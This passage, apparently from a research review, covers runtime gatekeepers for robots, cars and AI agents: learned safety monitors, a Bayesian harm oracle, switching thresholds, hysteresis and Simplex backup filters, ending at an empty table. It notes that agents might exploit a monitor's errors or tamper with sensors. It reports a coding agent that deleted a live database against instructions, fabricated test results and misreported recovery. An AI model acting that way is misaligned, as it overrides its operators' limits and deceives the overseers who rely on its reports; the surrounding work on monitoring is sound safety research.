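
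Measuring past errors cannot give a warning before the first surprise, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method does not guarantee safety. Its statistical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot causes harm. With the settings for their simulated arm, the error may exceed the radius in 30 per cent of steps, plus a margin that shrinks as the run gets longer.

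### What learned monitors have achieved

An imperfect forecast can still be useful. In Younger's tests, a violation soon followed 3 per cent of the steps where the plan failed the learned safety check and 0.04 per cent of those where it passed. Between 93 and 98 per cent of violations came after a failed check. About a fifth of all runs in the main comparison still ended in a violation, because the robot had no fallback and carried out plans that had failed the check.

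In *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a video model predicts the result of a robot arm's next sequence of movements, lasting about a second, before the arm carries it out. A small network scores the risk, and if the risk is too high, the arm falls back by retreating and planning again. The researchers compared this monitor with rejecting the same share of sequences at random, the kind of control that the highway study lacked, and with a perfect detector that rejected exactly the hazardous sequences. The table gives the share of trials with a hazardous event, such as a collision or a dropped object. Each figure is based on 80 trials.

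| | Standard scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Random rejection | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Monitor by Shan and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Random retreats helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right movements to reject. The arm also completed its tasks at least as often as before. A few hazards remained even with a perfect detector, and better forecasts of the next second would not have prevented them.

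These scenes were new, but the monitor had trained on the same tasks. On four unfamiliar tasks, it reduced hazardous trials by less, from 29.8 to 17.3 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards the monitor catches and the share of safe movements it allows, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The monitor's score fell from 92.1 per cent on familiar tasks to 75.9 per cent on the unfamiliar ones.

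A monitor with such accuracy figures can also raise many false alarms when hazards are rare. In the test on familiar tasks, the monitor caught 92.5 per cent of hazards and wrongly rejected 8.1 per cent of safe movements, but hazards made up 45 per cent of the examples. If only one movement in a hundred were hazardous, roughly nine out of ten alarms would be false. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a monitor's precision at the hazard rate it will meet in use, and counting false alarms per hour of operation.

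### When monitor and policy fail together

Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in 1 per cent of situations and its monitor misses 10 per cent of dangers. If the two kinds of error are independent, a dangerous action gets through in 0.1 per cent of situations. But if the monitor fails in the same situations as the policy, the figure could be as high as 1 per cent, the same as with no monitor. This can happen when both rely on the same camera or learned from the same data.

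Shan and colleagues' monitor uses the policy's own video model, so the two could share weaknesses. In their tests, the monitor was more accurate with that model (89.7 per cent) than with a separately trained one of the same design (87.6 per cent). But a model that is better on average could still fail at the worst moments, so it matters more how many of the policy's own hazardous proposals the monitor caught. It caught 82.0 per cent of them, compared with 92.5 per cent in the earlier test. Shared weaknesses might explain the drop, but the catch rate of a rival monitor with a separate world model fell further, from 86.1 to 69.9 per cent. The policy's own mistakes were probably harder to recognise.

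This comparison does not cover faulty sensors, because a separate model that receives the same bad images can make the same mistake. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends introducing sensor faults, delayed alerts and missing backup controllers during testing. Cao and Bansal ran tests of this kind with old observations, and the older monitors did badly.

### Planning for the worst plausible theory

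Better measurements can reveal that a model is wrong, but a gatekeeper may have to act before it can determine which model is right. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses this by learning models that give each possible change of state a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Its monitors were more accurate and more cautious than alternatives, especially those without a model.

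In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a gatekeeper that estimates the probability of harm under every theory of the world that remains plausible, and vetoes an action if the highest estimate exceeds a limit. It uses the highest estimate because an average could hide a danger that only one theory predicts, even if that theory is correct.

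Let *D* be the data so far and *P*(*τ*) the plausibility of theory *τ* before any data, called its prior. Its plausibility after the data, *P*(*τ* | *D*), is called its posterior, and depends on the prior and on how well the theory predicted the data. Rank the theories by posterior, highest first. A theory stays in the plausible set *K* if its posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. Write *τ*\* for the true theory, *x* for the situation and proposed action, and *H* = 1 for harm. If

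*α* < *δP*(*τ*\*),

then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*P*(*H* = 1 | *x*, *τ*\*, *D*) ≤ the maximum of *P*(*H* = 1 | *x*, *τ*, *D*) over all *τ* in *K*,

at every time and for every proposed action. In words, the real risk is no higher than the worst plausible forecast.

The proof shows that the posterior of the true theory *τ*\* is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If *τ*\* generates the data, the expected value of 1/*P*(*τ*\* | *D*) never increases, so the chance that this quantity ever grows to 1/*δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*. If it never grows that much, the posterior of *τ*\* always stays above *α*, which keeps *τ*\* in the set. The maximum harm predicted by theories in the set is then at least the harm *τ*\* predicts.

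The conditions are demanding. The list of theories must be countable and must include the true theory from the start, with a prior above zero. The posteriors must be exact. To choose *α*, designers also need some idea of how small the true theory's prior might be. But the data need not be independent samples from an unchanging world, which matters because a machine's actions affect what it observes next.

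Suppose an autonomous car must decide whether to overtake while another vehicle approaches. The numbers in this example are invented, and the three theories started with equal prior probabilities.

| Theory about the oncoming driver | Posterior | Share of combined posterior | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a steady speed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Speeds up | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2% |
| Drifts across the centre line | 0.05 | 0.05 | 30% |

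The posterior-weighted average risk is 2.1 per cent, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 5 per cent would allow the manoeuvre. With *α* = 0.01, all three theories stay in the plausible set, the highest forecast is 30 per cent and the gatekeeper vetoes the manoeuvre. With *α* = 0.1, the theory of the drifting driver leaves the set, the highest forecast falls to 2 per cent and the gatekeeper lets the car overtake. But the bound then holds with a probability of only about 70 per cent, compared with nearly 97 per cent for *α* = 0.01.

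More data can resolve the disagreement. Suppose the oncoming driver then stays in lane, which is ten times less likely under the drifting theory than under the others. The drifting theory's posterior probability falls to about 0.5 per cent, so even the gatekeeper with *α* = 0.01 drops it and allows the car to overtake.

### When every action looks dangerous

With a thousand equally likely theories instead of three, a 95 per cent guarantee requires *α* to be below 0.00005. A theory then stays in the set until its posterior is tiny, and with so many theories, at least one will often predict harm from any given action.

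Bengio and colleagues saw this in an experiment where an agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on which of 1,024 hidden patterns applied. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. The gatekeeper rejected almost every action when *α* was close to 0, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When *α* was close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a gatekeeper that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95 per cent guarantee would again need *α* below 0.00005, which would make the gatekeeper over-cautious.

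In the experiment, the game stopped harmlessly if the gatekeeper rejected everything. A car in moving traffic has no such option, because braking and staying in lane are also actions, and some plausible theory may predict that either would lead to a crash. The gatekeeper would have to assess the backup policy in the same way as the policy it replaces, and choose between them even when the forecast danger of both exceeds the limit.

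Bengio and colleagues consider excessive caution an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but they have no bound on how much their method would hamper an agent. They also lack an efficient way to calculate the posteriors for realistic theories, or to find the plausible theory that predicts the most danger while the system is running. They hope that neural networks trained in advance can do much of this computation. Because a complete theory of the world would be too large to use, they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong.

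Defining harm is difficult too. People would want to describe it in ordinary language, which the system would have to turn into events with probabilities. Also, as long as the sensors work, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when the sensors record it. With a small enough *α*, both theories will probably stay in the plausible set. The gatekeeper could then veto the first attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

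Finally, the guarantee assumes exact probabilities, while a practical gatekeeper would use a neural network's approximations. Bengio and colleagues do not yet know how to correct for the network's errors, or how to make sure the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit those errors.

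## At what level of risk should control switch, and when should it switch back?

Even an accurate forecast doesn't determine how much risk to allow before control switches. Walters and colleagues chose their highway threshold by hand. A designer who can roughly quantify the drawbacks of caution and the harm from accidents can calculate a threshold instead.

### What caution costs and what it saves

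Divide the system's running time into short intervals. Under the nominal policy, each interval carries an accident probability *p*, and an accident costs *C*. The cautious policy costs *k* per interval, for example in lost time, and removes a fraction *r* of the accident risk. The expected cost of an interval is then *pC* under the nominal policy and *k* + (1 − *r*)*pC* under the cautious one. Caution is cheaper when *rpC* is greater than *k*, which means when

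*p* > *k*/(*rC*).

If *k* is 2, *r* is 0.8 and *C* is 1,000, the threshold is 2/800, or 0.25 per cent. Making accidents ten times as bad lowers the threshold to 0.025 per cent. A cautious policy that removes only 40 per cent of the risk raises it to 0.5 per cent, because there is less to gain from switching. If caution had no drawbacks, the threshold would be zero and the system should always be cautious.

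The formula treats *r* as fixed, but caution usually helps less the later it starts. A monitor with enough computing power can avoid guessing *r* by simulating both policies from the current state and comparing their expected losses.

The handover itself can also cause an accident, say because the car brakes in front of a close follower. Let *h* be the probability of that. If the system then stays cautious for *n* intervals of similar risk, switching pays when

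*p* > *k*/(*rC*) + *h*/(*rn*).

With *h* at 0.1 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.375 per cent for a single interval of caution but only to about 0.26 per cent for ten. Switching back carries the same risk, so the system should return to the nominal policy only when

*p* < *k*/(*rC*) − *h*/(*rn*).

For a single interval, control should switch back when the risk falls below 0.125 per cent. Between 0.125 and 0.375 per cent, the best choice is to leave control where it is. The penalty for a handover therefore produces hysteresis without a separate rule.

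The same calculation applies when control passes to a person. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives a cost formula for office software in which an autonomous step costs *c*ₐ, a step handled by a person costs *c*ₕ, and each autonomous error adds a penalty *λ*. If the person never makes mistakes, the formula implies that a step should go to the person when the software's chance of error exceeds (*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ)/*λ*.

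Pal and Bhattacharya studied the trade-off in a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases. A simple simulated agent learned from the earlier cases and then had to choose the next step in 50,347 later ones. It called a person when it had seen too few similar situations, when a lot of money was involved, or when past practice left the next step too uncertain. The table shows what happened as the researchers relaxed the limit on uncertainty.

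| Limit on uncertainty | Steps per case sent to a person | Cases completed without an agent error |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| Medium | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| Loose | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Moving from the loose limit to the medium one takes about 8 extra human steps for each additional case completed correctly, and moving from medium to strict takes about 13. A company that values a correct case at ten human steps should therefore stop at the medium limit. These figures depend on the generous assumption that people always got their steps right, and on the harsh one that any agent choice that differed from the historical record was an error, even if it would have been acceptable.

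### Most alarms can be false

A gatekeeper does not see *p* directly. It sees an alarm, and as with the robot-arm monitor, most alarms are false if danger is rare enough. Suppose 1 interval in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the rest. This is what to expect in 100,000 intervals:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
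| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22.

If the alarm triggers an automatic switch that costs nothing, the 1,998 false alarms do no harm. They may be acceptable even at a cost of 2 per switch. If one dangerous interval in ten would end in an accident without a switch, an alarm means an accident risk of about 0.45 per cent. This is above the threshold of 0.25 per cent, so switching is worthwhile even though 21 out of 22 switches are unnecessary.

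If the supervisor calls a person instead, at a cost of 20 rather than 2, the threshold rises to 2.5 per cent, and the same alarm no longer justifies the interruption. People may also stop responding promptly to a robot whose alarms are nearly always false, which is one reason to limit how often it may ask for help.

One solution is to let the first alarm trigger the automatic switch, and to call a person only if a second check agrees. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 69 per cent of the calls will be for real dangers, and the two checks will still catch 90 per cent of all dangers. Two checks that use the same camera will do worse, because their errors won't be independent.

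Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Smoothing the data involves the same trade-off. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a gatekeeper for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The robot estimates how sharply the path bends by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. With 5 waypoints on either side, the estimate follows sharp turns well, but noise sets off false alarms. With 30, the noise averages out, but the robot can underestimate a sudden bend, and the gatekeeper may then intervene too late. The researchers used 5 in idealised simulations and 30 on the real robot.

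### Keeping control from flickering

With a single threshold, small errors in the risk estimate make control switch back and forth when the true risk is close to that threshold. *Eureka* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents for scientific research, which can switch repeatedly between a general way of working and a specialised one as their cost estimates fluctuate. Its remedy is hysteresis, which uses a separate threshold for switching in each direction.

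The gap between the thresholds should be wide enough that noise in the risk estimate cannot by itself switch control back and forth. If the estimate is never wrong by more than *ε* and the true risk stays constant, two readings can differ by at most 2*ε*, so a gap wider than that is enough. A monitor that counts crashes in 128 rollouts cannot prevent this switching near a threshold of 0.25 per cent, because its lowest reading above zero is 1/128, or 0.78 per cent. If the true risk is 0.25 per cent, about 73 per cent of its forecasts will be zero and the rest will be 0.78 per cent or more, so control will keep switching if both thresholds lie between zero and 0.78 per cent. Averaging several forecasts makes the readings steadier but delays the response.

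Hysteresis can also fail when the monitor simulates whichever policy is currently in control. For example, with the thresholds of 0.375 and 0.125 per cent, the gatekeeper switches to caution on a stretch of road where the nominal policy has a risk of 0.5 per cent. Caution removes 80 per cent of the risk, which lowers the next forecast to 0.1 per cent. The gatekeeper then switches back, and the forecast returns to 0.5 per cent, so control keeps switching although nothing on the road has changed. The highway gatekeeper, with its thresholds of 2.2 and 1.8, is exposed to this problem because it forecasts the current policy. The monitor can avoid the problem by simulating the nominal policy when deciding whether to switch back.

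Another remedy is a minimum time in each mode, called a *dwell time*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one to decide when a robot's proven controller may give control back. The robot must first have time to settle, because rapid switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself.

A small invented example shows how. A robot has a sideways error *x*, in centimetres, and a heading error *y*, in degrees. At each step, controller A corrects the heading completely but leaves the robot 2 centimetres off its path for every degree of heading error it started with. Controller B returns the robot to its path but leaves it pointing 2 degrees off for every centimetre:

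A: (*x*, *y*) → (2*y*, 0)

B: (*x*, *y*) → (0, 2*x*)

Either controller alone brings both errors to zero in two steps. If the two alternate, the error doubles every time:

| Step | Controller | Sideways error (cm) | Heading error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 16 |

Each controller creates the kind of error that the other makes worse. If each controller had to run for at least two steps, both errors would have been zero before the first switch.

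Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain such runaway errors as a failure to absorb the energy that frequent switching adds. If every controller is exponentially stable, meaning that errors under it eventually shrink at least as fast as some decaying exponential, then there is always a dwell time long enough to keep the whole system stable. Not every interval has to be that long. It is enough if the number of switches up to time *t* satisfies

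*N*(*t*) ≤ *N*₀ + *t*/*τ*

for a large enough average dwell time *τ*. With *N*₀ = 2 and *τ* = 10 seconds, for instance, the system may switch up to eight times in the first minute, and some of those switches may come in quick succession. This flexibility matters for safety. A strict minimum time in the nominal mode would stop the gatekeeper from responding to a danger that appears just after it has handed control back.

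Testing a few switching speeds is not enough to find a safe one. *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs* (2013) proves that randomly switching between two stable systems can produce a combined system that alternates between stable and unstable any number of times as the switching gets faster. In an example from *Stability Criteria via Common Non-strict Lyapunov Matrix for Discrete-time Linear Switched Systems* (2011), switching between two stable systems preserves stability under every pattern in a broad class except strict alternation. A test with random patterns would probably miss this exception, but a gatekeeper that keeps switching control back and forth could produce it.

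Designers can also blend the two controllers gradually instead of switching between them. If *u*₁ is the nominal command and *u*₂ the cautious one, the system carries out

*u* = (1 − *σ*)*u*₁ + *σu*₂,

where *σ* rises from 0 to 1 as danger approaches. The motion is smoother, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. The mixture is in effect a third policy, and a proof that the cautious controller is safe does not cover it. The highway cars, which shifted their driving settings over ten steps, avoided averaging steering commands in this way, but they still spent those steps under settings that belonged to neither policy.

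Some systems need little extra protection against flicker. Jäger and colleagues had their robot return control to the nominal controller once a combined measure of its position and heading errors fell below a limit, which they tested at 80, 90 and 100 per cent of its full value. In ten simulated runs per setting, the choice had no systematic effect on how far the robot strayed, probably because even the full limit was far enough inside the region where the gatekeeper let the nominal controller drive. The monitor's forecast time mattered much more. On a circular path, the simulated robot strayed no more than the allowed one metre when the monitor forecast half a second ahead, but exceeded it when the forecast covered only a quarter of a second.

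### When one error makes the next more likely

Risk can come from outside the system, but a software agent can also raise its own risk because it builds on its earlier output. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file. The edit produces a misleading result, which makes the agent's next diagnosis worse.

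They model this with a *Hawkes process*, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest form, the error rate at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *a*e^(−*β*(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where the sum covers all past errors, at times *tᵢ*. The agent makes errors at a background rate *μ*, each error adds *a* to the rate, and the addition fades at speed *β*. Yan and colleagues distinguish two types of error, each of which can raise the rate of both. A *state error* is a false belief about the project, and an *action error* is an action that is invalid or impossible in the circumstances.

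We can use the model to estimate how long to stay cautious after an error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the background rate is 0.01 errors per minute, an error adds 0.05, *β* is 0.5 per minute and the threshold for handing control back is 0.02. After a single error, the rate falls below the threshold after ln(0.05/0.01)/0.5, or about 3.2 minutes. A second error during that time would extend the wait, whereas a fixed dwell time ignores the number of errors.

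Yan and colleagues used records of real agents to test whether error history improves predictions. Their first dataset, AgentLogs, contains sessions of coding agents on GitHub, a site for sharing and editing code. In one session, the agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right location. Three minutes later, the agent reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected the code containing that setup.

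The researchers labelled errors in 163 sessions from five projects and tested their predictions on 78 held-back sessions, which contained 52 errors. They compared a Hawkes model, which uses the history of earlier errors, with a model that used only the same background information, such as the project and the time since the session began. The Hawkes model's log likelihood, a score for how well a model predicts the data, was 15.3 points higher, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.1 to 25.2. This is equivalent to making each of the 52 errors about a third more probable. Around two-thirds of the gain came from predicting when errors would occur and the rest from predicting their type.

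The second dataset, ODCV-Bench, has 950 runs in which 12 AI models worked through tasks with conflicting goals. The researchers predicted whether each of 9,017 decisions would contain a technical failure, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, and 270 did. Using error history raised the prediction score by 4.2 points per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0), which is equivalent to giving each failure a predicted probability about 15 per cent higher.

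Both gains are modest, and the first is uncertain. Only 8 of the 78 coding sessions contained more than one error. In an earlier test on 26 of the same sessions, the 95 per cent interval for this gain included zero. Yan and colleagues enlarged the test set after exploring the data, and they describe both analyses as exploratory.

Clusters also do not prove that one error causes the next. A hard task produces many errors close together even if none of them affects the others, and Yan and colleagues list hidden differences in difficulty as one possible explanation for the clusters. If errors do cause further errors, a person who steps in early can prevent the later ones. If the task is simply hard, recent errors still predict more errors, but the person may struggle with it too.

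### Choosing how much to check and when to hand over

Nobody took control from an agent in those records, so all of Yan and colleagues' results about handovers come from a simulated project. The project has two modes. In one, an AI works alone with minimal automatic checks. In the other, a person directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how much effort *e*, from 0 to 1, to spend on checking. If *H* is the part of the error rate due to past errors, checking reduces the total rate to

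*λ* = *μ* + (1 − *e*)*H*.

Full effort therefore stops errors from spreading but does not reduce the background rate, which alone produces an average of 4.8 errors per run. Most versions of the simulation had between 5 and 6 errors in total. The benefit of checking is an assumption, though experiments in which feedback improved AI code repair give it some support.

A learned controller chooses the checking effort, the pace of the project work and the *switching rate* together. The switching rate sets how urgently a handover should happen but does not fix its exact moment. At a constant rate *ν*, the average wait is 1/*ν*, and the probability of a switch within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*νt*). At the highest rate allowed, the average wait is about 3 per cent of a run. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an emergency stop and that critical incidents may need an immediate override.

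The controller receives 40 running counts of past errors, which fade at different speeds, instead of the true error rates. It learns by trial and error to maximise a score that rewards progress and final quality and penalises operation, checking, handovers and instability in the project. The table gives average scores over 4,096 simulated runs, and higher is better.

| Who is in control | AI starts | Person starts |
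|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person throughout | – | −96.0 |
| Learned switching without the fading counts | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Learned switching with the fading counts | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Learned switching with the counts beat both fixed arrangements and came close to the benchmark. Without the counts, a controller that started with the person in charge did worse than never switching, so the option to hand over control does not help by itself. But the counts did not help two other learning algorithms the researchers tried, and the comparison used only one trained controller of each kind.

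A better score also does not mean a safer project. Keeping the person in control throughout gave the steadiest progress and the highest final quality, but cost the most to operate. The learned controller scored better because it saved money, though its progress was somewhat less steady and its final quality somewhat lower.

In runs that started with the AI in control, raising the fixed cost of human control from 25 per cent below its normal level to 25 per cent above cut the person's share of time in control from 76 to 14 per cent. The proportion of runs with at least three errors in quick succession rose from 37 to 57 per cent. When each error had a stronger effect on later ones, the controller gave the person more time in control, and the runs had slightly fewer errors than when the effect was weak.

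The fee for each handover produced the hysteresis that the simple cost formula predicts. In the full-information benchmark, the best switching rate is

*ν* = (*gain* − 0.20)/0.30,

limited to values between 0 and 4, where *gain* is the improvement in the expected future score from changing mode and 0.20 is the fee. Until the gain exceeds the fee, control stays where it is. For the learned controller, raising the fee from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the average number of handovers from 1.9 to 0.7 in runs that started with the person, and increased the person's share of the time from 58 to 82 per cent.

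All of this assumes that the controller detects every error as soon as it happens. Yan and colleagues recall that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. It had already fabricated data and test results, which a supervisor could have treated as a warning if they had discovered the fabrications in time. Yan and colleagues expect that sustained supervision may be worth more when errors take long to surface, because further errors may have built up by the time a reactive gatekeeper calls for help.

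## When can switching to a backup guarantee safety?

Even a well-chosen risk threshold allows some accidents. Some designers try to prove that their gatekeeper will never let the system enter a forbidden state, even if the nominal policy is badly flawed. Such proofs exist and their logic is simple, but they hold only while the designers' model of the machine and its surroundings is accurate. The protection also usually makes the system slower.

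### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha in 2001. An untrusted, high-performance controller, the nominal policy, runs the system. A simpler controller that engineers have verified serves as the backup policy. A decision module, the gatekeeper, monitors the system's state and switches to the backup before the system leaves the region that the backup can handle.

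The design suits machines that run on neural networks, because engineers can't verify the larger networks directly. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, since formally verifying such models runs into severe problems of scale and specification. Engineers can verify the safety mechanism instead. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when they change that controller.

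The guarantee depends on a set of *recoverable states*. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, would avoid every forbidden state and reach a *terminal set* within a fixed time. The terminal set contains states where the backup can keep the system forever, such as standing still in a safe place. Every recoverable state is in the safe set, but some states in the safe set are not recoverable because avoiding danger from them requires actions that this backup does not include.

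At each check, the gatekeeper predicts where the nominal policy's next command would take the system. It allows the command if the path avoids forbidden states and ends in a recoverable state. Otherwise, the backup takes over. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it will also be in one at the next check. Either the gatekeeper allowed a command that leads to a recoverable state, or the backup was in control and can still reach the terminal set because it could at the previous check. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the system never enters a forbidden state.

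The argument makes no assumption about how the nominal policy picks its commands. The system would stay safe even if the commands were random, though it would be useless. Simulating a few seconds ahead can be enough. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove that a plan is safe for all time if it stays safe until it reaches the terminal set, because the backup never leaves that set afterwards.

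### A car, a wall and a wet road

Take a car driving at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) towards a wall. Its backup is full braking, which slows it by 8 m/s², so it needs

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

to stop. If the gatekeeper checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres between checks. It may hold its speed only while at least 27 metres remain, because one interval later it will still have the 25 metres it needs. At any shorter distance it has to brake.

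If the nominal policy issues a reckless command, such as accelerating at 3 m/s², the check fails sooner. The car would be travelling at 20.3 m/s at the end of the interval and would need another 25.8 metres to stop, so the gatekeeper rejects the command unless about 27.8 metres remain.

A gatekeeper that tests only the present state leaves out the extra 2 metres. It would let the car continue at 25.1 metres from the wall and brake only at the next check, at 23.1 metres. The car would then hit the wall at about 5.5 m/s.

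Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², while the gatekeeper still calculates with 8. The car starts to brake somewhere between 27 and 25 metres from the wall. In the worse case its speed at impact is

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) ≈ 14 m/s,

and in the better case it is only slightly lower. Every component has worked as designed and the proof contains no mistake, but it is a proof about a car on a dry road. As Hobbs and colleagues put it, guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

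Designers usually address this by proving safety for a range of conditions. If they assume only that the car can brake at 4 m/s² or more, it must start braking with at least 52 metres of clear road left. The guarantee then covers wet roads as well as dry ones, though not ice, but the car must drive more slowly on dry roads. With 40 metres of clear road ahead, it could drive at up to 24.5 m/s under the original rule but only 17.5 m/s under the stricter one.

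### Three ways to use a backup

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods in a common notation. A plan that follows the nominal policy for *T* seconds and then the backup for *B* seconds is *valid* if it avoids every forbidden state and ends in the terminal set. The time between checks is Δ.

*Model predictive shielding* tests a single plan, with *T* = Δ. The monitor simulates the nominal policy for one interval, then the backup from the resulting state. If the plan is valid, the nominal policy keeps control until the next check; otherwise, the backup takes over. The rule that stopped the car at 27 metres works this way.

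*Michigan's gatekeeper algorithm*, developed at the University of Michigan, tests many switching times up to a search horizon *H* and keeps the latest one that works:

*T*\* = the largest *T* between 0 and *H* for which the plan is valid.

The system commits to that plan, so it follows the nominal policy for up to *T*\* seconds and then switches to the backup. Meanwhile, the gatekeeper looks for a new valid plan that would postpone the switch. If it finds none, the system keeps following the old plan. The guarantee therefore requires a valid plan at the start.

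Agrawal and Panagou also derive a limit on the resulting loss of performance. The system follows the nominal policy exactly until the switch, so any loss comes from the part of the plan after *T*\*. Suppose each second of deviating from the nominal plan adds one penalty point, the horizon is 10 seconds and the latest valid switch is at 6 seconds. The plan then gets at most 4 more penalty points than the best possible safe plan. The gatekeeper can calculate this limit while the system is running, and designers can treat a limit that stays high as a sign to look for a better backup.

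*Backup control barrier functions* adjust the nominal command instead of switching to another policy. The monitor simulates the backup from the present state and records *h*, the smallest safety margin anywhere along the rollout. As long as *h* is not negative, the backup would work. The gatekeeper then chooses the command *u* that is closest to the nominal command *u*ₙ without letting the margin shrink too fast:

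minimise |*u* − *u*ₙ|², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The constant *α* sets how quickly the system may use up its margin. When *h* reaches zero, it may not shrink at all. (In practice, the calculation applies a separate constraint at each of a finite number of points along the rollout.)

For the car, *h* is the distance left over after full braking, *d* − *v*²/2*a*. With *α* set to 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s may hold its speed 45 metres from the wall. At 35 metres it must brake by at least 4 m/s², and at 25 metres by its maximum of 8 m/s². Passengers would feel a gradual slowdown instead of an emergency stop. The backup is used here only to calculate the margin and never drives the car. Hobbs and colleagues note that such methods avoid the abrupt switching of Simplex but need derivatives of the model and generally more computing power.

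### Which method intervenes least?

Kim and colleagues compare the methods by the states in which each leaves the nominal command unchanged. They prove that Michigan's algorithm leaves it unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, provided the search horizon is at least one interval long. This is because, if the plan with *T* = Δ is valid, the latest valid switch is at Δ or later, so the nominal policy keeps control. Model predictive shielding is thus a special case of Michigan's algorithm that tries only one switching time.

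The result for barrier functions is weaker. Michigan's algorithm leaves the command unchanged in the interior of the region where barrier functions leave it unchanged, meaning at recoverable states whose recoverable neighbours also need no correction. The proof fails at the edge of that region, so Kim and colleagues do not claim that Michigan's algorithm always intervenes less. Both theorems also compare single decisions from the same state, not whole journeys, on which two methods soon reach different states.

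The difference comes from what Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". A gatekeeper may interrupt a safe nominal policy because the backup is about to become unavailable. Suppose a car is driving in a clear lane and its backup is to move to an empty lane two lanes over. A lorry in the lane between is about to draw level and will block the way for three seconds. Model predictive shielding makes the car change lanes at once, because the backup works now but will not work one interval from now. Michigan's algorithm lets the car stay in its lane, because the car can do so safely until the lorry has passed and still move over afterwards.

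Kim and colleagues simulated a highway case much like this one and a robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed, but the robot could shelter in a side pocket. The table gives averages over five runs of each.

| Method | Hallway: nominal policy in control | Hallway: reached goal | Highway: nominal policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|
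| Backup barrier functions | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Michigan's algorithm | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the other two methods sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never got through. Michigan's algorithm let it leave after one pass, once a later retreat was possible. Testing all the switching times in parallel took 1.3 milliseconds per decision, about as long as model predictive shielding. But with a short search horizon or widely spaced switching times, Michigan's algorithm behaves almost like the simpler related method. The test was also small, with five runs in two scenarios, and one of the researchers, Dimitra Panagou, helped to develop the algorithm.

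Intervening less has a drawback that the percentages do not measure. While the lorry blocks the way, the car has no backup, so its safety depends on a three-second forecast of the nominal policy and the lorry. If the lorry slows down and stays alongside, the gatekeeper's committed plan is no longer valid. Model predictive shielding would already have moved the car to the empty lane. A designer who trusts the backup but doubts the traffic forecast might reasonably prefer model predictive shielding, even though it intervenes more often.

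### Tests with learned controllers

The nominal policies in those simulations were conventional controllers. Engineers most want a guarantee for learned controllers, which are the harder case.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* reports 30 simulated runs per controller with a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. One learned controller was fully trained. The researchers had stopped the training of another early, so that it would drive badly. The backup was a simple path follower limited to 0.5 m/s. These are the results on a square track with sharp corners:

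| Controller | Greatest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
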